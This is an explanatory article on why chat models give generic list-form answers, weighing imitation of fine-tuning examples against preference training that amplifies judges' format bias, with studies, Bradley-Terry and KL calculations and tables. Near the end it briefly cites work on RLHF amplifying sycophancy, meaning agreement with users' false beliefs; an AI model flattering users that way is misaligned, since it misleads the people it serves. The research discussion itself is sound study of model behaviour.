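# Generic List-Form Answers from Chat Models

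## What a generic list-form answer is

A generic list-form answer is a reply from a chat model that answers an open question with separate, parallel points, gives them equal weight, and would fit many other questions with little change. A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Such answers annoy some users. In the OpenAI forum thread *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, a user named Sam asked for a setting that would make ChatGPT reply in paragraphs, and another post complained that version 5.2 kept using bullet points when asked for a draft email. Accounts differ over whether models copy the habit from example answers, whether training on people's preferences rewards it, whether it serves readers, and whether it replaces argument.

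An invented but typical case shows the type. Someone asks, "Should I leave my job to retrain as a nurse?", and the model replies:

> Leaving your job to retrain as a nurse is a big decision. Here are some key factors to consider:
>
> 1. **Finances:** Retraining costs time and money. Review your savings and explore funding options.
> 2. **Motivation:** Nursing can be deeply rewarding. Reflect on why the change appeals to you.
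> 3. **Lifestyle:** Shift work can be demanding. Consider how it would affect your family.
> 4. **Job market:** Demand for nurses is strong. Research the openings in your local area.
> 5. **Alternatives:** Other healthcare roles also exist. Explore whether one might suit you better.
>
> Ultimately, the move could be very fulfilling, but it also carries real risks, and the right choice depends on your goals and circumstances.

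Each of the five points consists of a bold heading, a colon, a five-word statement and an instruction, in that order. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), a study of how well people spot machine-written text, describes the same pattern of bold header, colon and description in its guide to the signs of such text.

The answer also gives its points equal weight. Money and the existence of other healthcare roles get twelve words each, although a shortage of money could rule out the whole plan. The numbering suggests a ranking, but readers wouldn't notice if points 2 and 4 were swapped. The points aren't connected either. Strong demand for nurses affects how soon the asker could earn back the cost of the course, but cost and demand appear three lines apart, and no sentence relates them. The closing line gives no definite advice.

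A friend might instead say that if your savings cover the fees and the rent, money isn't the problem, and you need to find out whether you can live with night shifts. They might suggest working a few as a care assistant before you resign. That reply draws on the same considerations as points 1 and 3, but it treats night shifts as relevant only once the money question is answered, and it ends in advice.

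### Marks, organisation and content

The nursing answer has three properties, each of which can occur without the other two. *List marks* are the visible signs of a list: bullets, numerals, line breaks and bold lead-ins. *List-form organisation* means that the content is divided into separate parallel points, with or without list marks. *Generic content* is content that would suit many other questions or askers.

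The method section of a recipe resembles a generic list-form answer only in its numbering. The steps are not parallel, because the cook bakes in step 4 what they mixed in step 3. They are also specific to the dish, since baking most other dishes for 25 minutes at 180°C would ruin them.

An answer can be organised as a list without being generic or formatted as a list. Suppose the would-be nurse got this reply: "First, you have saved enough for one year's rent and the course lasts three. Second, your daughter's school closes at three and the ward shift ends at eight. Third, the college in your town stops taking applications in January." The reply has no bullets or bold, and its details are specific to this asker. But it still makes three separate points and leaves the reader to work out what conclusion they support.

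An answer can be generic without being a list. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of a user who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One reply, in ordinary prose, is vague and tells the user to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends and family. The useful reply is a series of steps without list formatting. It tells the user to file for unemployment benefit that day because processing takes two to three weeks, work out monthly spending, check the options for continuing health cover before cancelling a policy, and start applying.

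Readers can tell form from content when asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed eight annotators 90 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair replying to the same question. The annotators rated separately how alike the two answers were in meaning and in form. A match in list use, where both answers used a list or neither did, correlated at 0.59 with the form ratings but only 0.16 with the meaning ratings, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. So a shared layout makes two answers look alike but is poor evidence that they make the same points.

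Layout includes both visible formatting and the order of an answer's parts. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test of how models correct the format of their answers, has separate categories for bullet lists, for a heading or paragraph structure that repeats across sections, and for answers built as a reusable outline. The last two are close to a *response template*, a recurring order of parts that a model fills with different content from one question to the next. The nursing answer follows a template, with an opening remark on the size of the decision, then five factors, then a balanced close. Deleting every numeral and asterisk would not change that order.

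### The swap test

A simple way to check whether an answer is generic is to paste it under another person's question and count the words that have to change. Under "Should I leave my job to retrain as a teacher?", only a few words of the nursing answer have to change, namely "nurse", "nursing", "shift work" and "healthcare". A milder version of the check keeps the question and changes only the asker. A single 24-year-old who lives with parents and a 51-year-old with a mortgage and two children could receive the same nursing answer word for word.

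The swap test counts against an answer only when the askers differ in a way that should have changed the advice. Directions for boiling an egg suit every asker, and nobody minds, because the cook's age and income don't affect how to boil an egg.

Researchers use similar checks. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, raters mentally delete the purely supportive sentences and judge whether a complete reply remains. This test detects replies that offer little besides support. The nursing answer contains almost no comfort, so the deletion would leave it nearly whole, but it would still fail the swap test. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) includes a rating item closer to the swap test, on whether a reply addresses the specific facts in a person's post "rather than giving generic advice".

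Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, in effect ran the swap on a large scale. They wrote 1,000 synthetic profiles of investment clients, varying age, income, savings, time horizon and appetite for risk almost independently, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 products. To compare two clients' portfolios, they added up the smaller of the two shares for each product, did the same for the larger shares, and divided the first sum by the second. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no products in common score 0. The average over all pairs of clients was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for the newer GPT-5.4, so neither model gave everyone the same advice.

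When Ross and Lo fitted simple statistical models to predict the allocations, a client's self-declared risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight across most of the models, and income accounted for very little. They call this pattern heuristic collapse and distinguish it from generic advice. The distinction exposes a weakness in the swap test, whose result depends on which clients are swapped. Replacing a cautious client with a bold one changes the portfolio a good deal, but replacing a client with an equally cautious one who has a different income may barely change it. A fair version of the test therefore changes one relevant fact at a time.

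### When a list is the right form

Questions plainly call for a list when they ask for steps to follow in order, an inventory such as a packing list, or options to compare on the same attributes. Northern Illinois University's *Using Bulleted and Numbered Lists*, a guide for people who write web pages, recommends numerals only where order matters and bullets for items such as the conditions of eligibility for a programme. It also recommends keeping the items grammatically parallel and using lists sparingly, since lists stop drawing the eye when they make up most of a page. The nursing answer keeps its items parallel but numbers them even though their order doesn't matter.

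Chat models rarely fail to recognize when a question calls for a list. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, found that most models almost never failed to produce one. They more often had trouble inferring which style of list was called for. The disputed cases are open questions like the one about nursing, where the considerations affect each other and the asker wants to know what to do.

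### How a chat model is trained

Several of the arguments about lists depend on when in training the habit begins. Developers start with a *base model*, which learns only to continue text. Given the question about nursing, a base model might continue with an answer, or with three more questions like those on a careers forum. Base models mostly write plain text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify which model wrote an answer from its Markdown alone. Markdown is the notation in which a pair of asterisks makes a word bold and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet. The classifier was right 73.1% of the time for chat models and 38.5% of the time for base models, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

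In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers collect example requests with good answers written by people or other models, and train the base model to imitate those answers.

The next stage needs *preference data*. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert describes how developers collect it. A labeller sees two answers to one request, often both from the model that has just been through SFT, and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Lambert stresses that the winning answer need not be good, only better than the other. So if both answers to the nursing question are generic lists, the label identifies the better generic list, and the data don't include the reply a friend would have given.

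From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If answer A scores 1 higher than answer B, the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

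Because r is a single number, it includes no separate score for layout. If a reward model has learned to add 1 for bullets, it would give a bulleted copy of an answer a 73% chance of being preferred over a plain copy with the same words. A human or machine judge with this tendency has a *format bias*, and Lambert counts formatting habits among the biases known to enter preference data.

The last step is *preference optimization*, which trains the chat model to produce the answers that the preference data favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For two families of open models, OLMo 3 and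 Tülu 3, the developers have released a copy from each stage, and from a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. Anyone can give all the copies the same question and see at which stage the lists appear.

### How researchers count lists

Most studies count list marks by matching patterns in the Markdown. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies votes between pairs of anonymous answers on a French government site. It counts a list item wherever a hyphen, asterisk or plus sign is followed by a space, or a number is followed by a full stop and a space. It counts text between two pairs of asterisks as bold. By these rules, the nursing answer has five list items and five bold spans.

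A raw count of list items favours long answers because it ignores length. Ten bullets make up much more of a 150-word answer than of a 1,500-word one. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) therefore records both the number of list items and the number per token, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counts headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists per 1,000 words. Qiu and colleagues measure whether an answer contains any list items and how many it has per 100 words.

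Pattern matching misses some lists entirely. The French rules don't match lines that start with a round bullet character or "1)". Qiu and colleagues run a full Markdown parser, then add patterns for the bullet lines it misses.

Lists without bullets or numbers are harder to detect. *Understanding Why ChatGPT Outperforms Humans in Visualization Design Advice* (2025) compared chart design advice from people and two versions of ChatGPT, and found words such as "first" and "lastly" only in the human answers. Some participants complained that the human answers lacked numbered points. Counting Markdown list items would miss an answer that relied on those words, although its writer may have organised it as a list. Such a count also doesn't measure how generic an answer is, since a recipe with five numbered steps gets the same score of five as the nursing answer.

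Subject to those limits, the counts of formatting are high. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of US adults to find out about a public issue, such as immigration or highway repair, by talking with ChatGPT. In the 747 usable conversations, nearly all of them with GPT-4o in November 2024, the average answer contained 6.78 bullet points, 1.92 numbered points, 2.55 headings and 10.63 stretches of bold text. Conversations ranged from no bullets to an average of 32 per answer. These were requests for information, which suit lists better than the nursing question does.

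More recently, Qiu and colleagues put 279 open-ended questions to 18 models released between 2024 and 2026, after removing any request for a particular format. Two answers from the same model to the same question differed in whether they used a list 7.2% of the time. The figure was 16.1% for two different models answering the same question, and 36.8% for answers drawn at random from all questions and models. So the question largely determines whether an answer uses a list, whichever model replies.

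The random-pair figure also narrows down the share of all answers that contain a list. If that share is p, two random answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so a figure of 36.8% means p is about 76% or about 24%. GPT-4o's bullet counts suggest the higher value, but many of the 279 questions asked for jokes, poems or short messages, which suggests the lower one. In the five model families with a release in each year, disagreement between models over whether to use a list fell by 39.8% from the 2024 releases to the 2026 releases.

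## The view that models copy lists from their training examples

On the imitation view, a chat model gives the would-be nurse five bold-headed points because it learned from many answers in that format. Base models learn from web pages and software documentation, which often present instructions and options as bullets. Many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also contain lists. Some of those answers come from other chat models, so one company's model can learn the style of another's.

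### A format the base model already has

The best-known support for this view comes from work on how little fine-tuning a base model needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the later training that makes it an assistant teaches it which formats to use with people. They trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 requests and answers, without preference data. Crowd workers compared its answers with GPT-4's on 300 new requests, and in 43% of cases they preferred the LIMA model's answer or saw no clear difference. They did so in 65% of cases when the comparison was with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

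A thousand examples can teach a model what an answer should look like, even if they can't teach it much about tax law or nursing. Many of these examples looked like lists. Zhou and colleagues took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and removed links, images and other web markup but kept code and lists. Another 200 examples were articles from wikiHow, which gives how-to advice in numbered steps. These articles were much longer than the other answers and, going by the average lengths in the paper, supplied roughly half of all the answer text.

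The selection also favoured generic content. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers that used "I" or "my", and they picked questions that made sense from the title alone. Their filter would have removed a reply such as "I retrained at 40 and couldn't stand the night shifts". The wikiHow articles were also generic, because each has to suit every reader. A model that imitated such answers could learn both to use lists and to give advice that isn't tailored to the person asking. This is an inference, because the LIMA experiments measured the quality of the answers, not how often they contained lists or how well they would fit other askers.

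### Comparing a chat model with its base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning changes by comparing chat models with the base models they came from. The chat model first writes a whole answer, always choosing its most probable next token. For each position in that answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and check how it ranks the chat model's next token. A position is unshifted if that token ranks first, meaning the base model would have written the same token, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

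Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the word "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember". Several of them begin lists: "Here" in "Here are some", "including" before a colon, and "1" before a full stop.

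These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning on layout, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's text so far. Suppose the chat model has begun the nursing answer with "Here are some key factors to consider:" and a "1." Any base model was trained on enough numbered lists to continue with an item and then a "2." Those later tokens would count as unshifted, although the base model on its own might never have started a list. So one or two shifted tokens near the beginning can turn a paragraph into a list. Lin and colleagues did find that the two models differed most over the first few tokens and less later in the answer.

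This result fits the view that models learn lists in pretraining and that later training only makes them start lists more often. It doesn't show which stage of later training is responsible, because Llama-2-Chat, the main chat model in the comparison, had been through both SFT and RLHF. Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two models whose only later training was SFT, and found a similarly small share of shifted tokens, including "Here". Imitation is therefore enough to produce the shift. But Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so Vicuna could have copied a pattern that preference training had produced in ChatGPT.

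Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant-like answers from base models without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts instructions and as few as three fixed example answers before each question. The example answers affirm the question, go through items or steps in detail, and end with a summary and a safety note, which is close to the template of the nursing answer. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on the researchers' tests. This result makes it plausible that two million training examples can teach a model a fixed layout. But Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in this style because they thought readers preferred it. They had noticed that people often disliked plain answers even when the facts were right, and found ChatGPT's answers better structured and more engaging.

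Later work has mostly challenged what the hypothesis implies about knowledge and reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the early studies showed that light methods can go some way towards making an assistant, but did not show how much of the full process is superficial. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models lies in stylistic tokens but finds that reasoning may be less superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats" precisely. It also notes that supporters rely on different evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how much a prompt alone can do.

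These objections leave the claim about lists largely intact, since few people doubt that fine-tuning changes layout. But even if later training selects a format, the model may not have copied it from examples, because a reward could also select it. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on maths and reasoning tasks, once after SFT and once after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, and GRPO changed less. SFT is therefore the more likely source of a broad change in style, but only compared with reinforcement learning for maths and reasoning, where a preference for attractive layout has little chance to affect training.

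### What an opening word can set off

If a few early tokens decide the form of an answer, changing them should change the form. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo-3-7B, the base model for the OLMo 3 chat models. They gave it maths problems, supplied the first token or two of the answer, and let it write the rest without changing its weights.

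| Opening word | What the model went on to write |
|---|---|
| Okay | Long deliberation, with remarks about double-checking |
| To | Textbook exposition, with phrases such as "First, we need to find" |
| Answer | A short line with the answer |
| Problem | In one example, a restatement of the task and a list of steps, but no answer |

Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To", in a sample of 2,000 responses for each opening. On a standard set of 500 problems, the model got 42% right when it chose its own opening and 78% when the researchers supplied a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning got 75%. With "Problem" as the opening, the original model got only 6.3% right, so a response can be laid out like a worked solution without containing one.

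Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. Late in its base training, Olmo-3-7B had learned from reasoning texts written by other models, and 83% of those texts began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the late-stage data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. With the original data, responses that opened with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time, and in one case the model invented a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, responses with that opening were correct 37.2% of the time, nearly as often as those that opened with "Okay". The researchers also tried putting "Okay" before the questions in short question-and-answer documents. A model trained on that version wrote a new question after "Okay" instead of solving the one it had been given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

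This is the best causal evidence for the imitation view, because when the researchers changed the examples, the style of response changed too. "Here are some key factors" could plausibly work like "Okay", as an opening that the model has learned to follow with a particular kind of text. But Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and checking phrases on maths problems, not lists in answers to open questions. They also tried openings on Llama-3.1-8B and found none that helped. They suggest that the effect may be especially strong in models whose training data repeatedly pair the same openings with the same kind of text.

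After the researchers removed every "okay" from the late-stage data, the model almost never began with the word, and its probability after the full stop and line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. When they supplied the word, the model still deliberated, probably because earlier training had taught it to. If lists work the same way, a model fine-tuned on examples without lists would rarely start one but could still write one if given the first "1."

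Reinforcement learning also raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would open its answer in the favoured way from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the trained model and the base model mostly predicted the same next tokens. So a model can learn a style by imitation and then use it more often because of a reward, and evidence of either process doesn't rule out the other.

### Learning from other models' answers

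In 2023 Lin and colleagues described answers from models such as GPT-4 as a main source of fine-tuning examples, alongside human writing. The practice is well documented for OLMo 3, whose developers publish their data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes two lines of OLMo 3 chat models. For the Think line, which reasons at length before it answers, the developers used about 2.3 million example responses from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, which answers directly, they started from the fine-tuned Think model and added about 2.2 million examples, including answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If GPT-4 tends to write lists, OLMo 3 has had many lists to copy.

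Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the models' answers were after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each request and compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. A wider spread means more varied answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

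| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both lines went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but on different data. The Think models, trained on examples from only two teachers, lost most of their variety at once. The Instruct model began fine-tuning from that narrowed state and recovered a median of 40% of the loss, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to its wider range of sources. Models that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of their variety. These results suggest that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the training method. But the two lines also used different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

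The 62% also doesn't show a growth in lists, because the embeddings measure variety of meaning. On a story-writing task, the Think model's answers became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. In a separate comparison of 500 pairs of answers, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.139 between how similar two answers' embeddings were and whether both used a list or neither did. Answers can also have little variety without being generic. A model could give the would-be nurse nearly the same answer 16 times and still make every sentence depend on the nurse's savings, daughter and local college. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone.

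### Similar answers from different companies

If developers train on each other's outputs, their models should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. The average similarity between the embeddings of two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical embeddings. Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open because the companies don't disclose how they train their models.

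Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores are less impressive than they look. The original comparison was with answers to different questions, whose similarity is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, since they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the threshold for convergence. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs passed that threshold,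 roughly two to three times the share among answers with different ideas. This excess is real but much smaller than the first comparison implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues have no human comparison. They tried to collect one but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers people sent in. Without a comparison, it is harder to tell whether the models are copying other chat models. In the researchers' sample of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models may be reproducing a human cliché from pretraining text, which would still be imitation, though not of other chat models. The models could also produce less common ideas. When the researchers reworded the request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers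 fell from 48% to about 35%.

The same sample provides a little evidence about list-form answers. Although the request was for a metaphor, 132 of the 750 answers listed several. Five of the 15 models, all from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, wrote most of these lists. If all three companies had trained on much the same example answers, the lists would probably be spread more evenly across the models.

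### Which habits the models share

An embedding combines everything about an answer in one measure, so it is a poor tool for finding out whether models share a layout. Qiu and colleagues replaced it with 25 separate measures. Four concern meaning and overlap in wording, two vocabulary, four grammar, and five structure, including length, headings and lists. The other ten cover style and presentation, from readability to bold text and stock openings. For each measure they calculated the average difference between two answers by the same model to the same question (D_same), by different models to the same question (D_different), and between answers drawn at random from all questions and models (D_random). They then combined the three in a normalised similarity score:

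N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if their answers to the same question are as far apart as random answers. For list use, the difference across their 18 models is 7.2% within a model, 16.1% between models and 36.8% between random answers, so N = (36.8 − 16.1) / (36.8 − 7.2) = 0.70. The table compares lists with some other conventions. Its last column covers only the five families with a release in each year, all open-weight.

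| Feature of the answer | N | Change in the difference between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a list | 0.70 | −39.8% |
| Contains a heading | 0.24 | +8.0% (too uncertain to tell from zero) |
| Stock opening, such as "Great question" | 0.12 | +85.1% |
| Stock closing, such as "I hope this helps" | 0.10 | +169.0% |

List use had a 0.59 correlation with readers' ratings of form, the highest of the 25 measures, ahead of list density at 0.548 and length at 0.412. So the models have converged on the feature that most affects whether two answers look alike, though their greetings and sign-offs have become more different.

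A high N doesn't by itself show that the models share a habit. The random pairs come from different questions, some of which call for a list and others for a poem. Fifty careful human writers answering the same question would also agree on list use more often than random answers do, and Qiu and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. The fall of 39.8% is more informative because the questions stayed the same from year to year, so they can't have caused it. It may partly reflect changes in the models' size and design, which the study could not hold constant.

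The fall in disagreement also does not show that lists have become more common, since two models would disagree equally often whether each used a list in 90% of its answers or in 10%. Newer models may agree because they all write lists, because they have all cut back, or because they have become better at using lists only for questions that need them.

The table raises a problem for the simplest form of the imitation view. If developers trained their models on whole GPT-4 answers, the models should have converged on its headings, greetings and farewells as well as its bullets. Developers may have deleted the greetings and farewells, which are easy to find, or rewritten them to make their products distinctive, while leaving the lists in. That would explain the pattern, but it is a guess about what companies do with their data.

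### The stage at which conventions appear

Qiu and colleagues also used the released copies of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 to compare the two model families' answers to 263 questions at each stage of training. Distinct conventions of layout, greeting and vocabulary emerged during SFT, as the imitation view predicts.

By the end of training, the two families differed more than they had after SFT in their use of headings, stock openings and stock closings, but less in how densely they used lists. Their answers also became closer in meaning, with the distance between their embeddings falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and then to 0.164 after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. SFT therefore gave these two families different formatting habits, and later training reduced the difference in list density. If the same happened across the industry, shared examples would be a poor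 explanation for the convergence on lists, and preference training would be a better one.

Two model families are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the Allen Institute for AI built both, so any convergence could come from shared data and methods. The published results for lists are also distances between and within models. They don't include the share of answers that contain a list at each stage, which is needed to tell whether SFT introduced most of the lists and DPO only evened out their density, or whether DPO added many more.

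The starting point is uncertain too, because base models don't reliably answer questions. Qiu and colleagues had to show them three example answers first, and treat the results only as a reference. One set of examples used list marks and bold text, and another had the same content in plain text. After the plain examples, a filter rejected 24% of the OLMo base model's answers and 18% of the Llama base model's as irrelevant, unfinished or cluttered with stray text. After the formatted examples, it rejected about 9% for each model. Perhaps formatting in the prompt makes a base model more likely to continue in the manner of a finished answer because the two often appeared together in its training data, but the filter results can't confirm this.

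### Shared data or shared rewards

If companies train their models on the same web pages, the same purchased examples and each other's outputs, one would expect the models to grow more alike in their use of lists. One would expect the same if companies train their models to please similar judges. Labellers in different companies may like the same layouts, and companies may use the same chat models as judges. For example, the preference data for OLMo 3's Instruct line include pairs that a GPT model judged. Reward models may then amplify these judges' preferences.

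Model-written examples make the two explanations hard to separate even when the training stages are known. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences before anyone used its answers to fine-tune OLMo 3. If those preferences made GPT-4 write more lists, a model fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4 will also write more lists, even before it has any preference training of its own. The lists that appear at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would then be copied from GPT-4, which would have learned to write them because they were rewarded.

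An experiment like the one with "chicken" could test this. A developer would fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same requests, one with the original example answers and the other with every list in those answers rewritten as connected prose. If only the first copy wrote lists, the examples would be responsible for the habit at that stage. Both copies would then go through the same preference training. If the copy trained on prose started writing lists, the reward would be able to produce the habit without lists in the fine-tuning examples, by drawing on what the base model had learned from the web.

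## The view that preference training rewards lists

On the preference view, a chat model gives the would-be nurse five points with bold headings because judges who compared answers during training chose lists slightly more often than prose, and optimization amplified that small preference until the model wrote lists routinely. Even on this view, the model may have first learned to write lists by imitation.

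Some developers tell their raters to reward layout. Under NVIDIA's rating guidelines, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reprints alongside an open set of human comparisons, raters should generally prefer answers whose paragraphs, lists or tables make them more readable. Readability ranks below helpfulness and correctness, so it should matter mostly when answers are otherwise about equal, which may happen often with open questions. For example, two answers to the nursing question can both be free of errors, and a rater who knows nothing about the asker's savings can judge the layout more easily than how well each answer suits the asker.

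### From a mild preference to a habit

Suppose judges compare equally good answers, one with a list and one without, and pick the list 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matches those choices gives the list a higher score by

r_list − r_plain = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

In the next step, training raises the average reward of the chat model's answers but charges a penalty for moving away from the model it started with, usually the one that came out of SFT. It looks for the model π that maximizes

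average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r / β)

With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.62 multiplies the odds of a list by exp(6.2), or about 490. A model that used lists 30% of the time started with odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Its new odds are about 210 to 1, so it uses lists 99.5% of the time, even though the judges chose against lists more than a third of the time.

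The result depends heavily on β. The table gives the final share of lists for a model that started at 30%.

| Judges pick the list | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 31% | 39% | 96% |
| 55% of the time | 34% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 65% of the time | 44% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result for RLHF and DPO and say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same with trivial choices, such as which of two synonyms to use. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty (β = 0), the optimal model ignores the minority's preference completely.

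### What the calculation assumes

The 99.5% figure applies to training that reaches the best possible solution. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, often well short of that solution.

It also assumes that a list earns the same bonus in every answer and that nothing else affects the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop this assumption. Their subject is the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any trait of an answer. Let g be 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for one without. In the notation used above, full optimization changes the share of lists by

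Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / E[exp(r / β)]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the starting model's own answers. Lists therefore become more common whenever they are overrepresented among the answers that score highest, whatever the reason. If list answers score well only because they tend to be longer or more thorough, training that favours length or thoroughness will bring in more lists too.

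When β is small, a few high-scoring answers can determine what the optimal model writes. Suppose every plain answer scores 0.5, while nine in ten list answers score 0 and the rest score 2. Lists average only 0.2, but at β = 0.1 the optimal model would write almost nothing except the lists that score 2.

Finally, the calculation treats the starting rate of 30% as the chance of a list on every question. If the model instead always used lists for 30% of questions and never for the rest, optimization would change nothing, because it can only make an answer more likely if the model already produces it sometimes. Preference training therefore depends on imitation to produce some lists first, but a small chance of a list is enough. On a question where the starting model writes a list 1% of the time, the same bonus at β = 0.1 raises the rate to 83%.

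### Testing judges with matched pairs

The calculation depends on judges favouring lists for their own sake, which records of past choices can't establish. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in nearly 50,000 human votes between chat models, 38.8% of the winning answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the losing ones. But the winning answers were also longer, at 192 words against 160, so the voters may have wanted the extra material.

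Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers that differed in only one feature of format. They collected answers from seven open chat models, picked 200 that contained a list, and removed the list formatting to make a second version of each. They did the same for bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". Then they recorded how often each of seven machine judges favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge that ignored format would score about 50%.

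| Judge | How it judges | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers directly | 93.5% | 97% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Writes out its judgement | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 84% | 77.5% |
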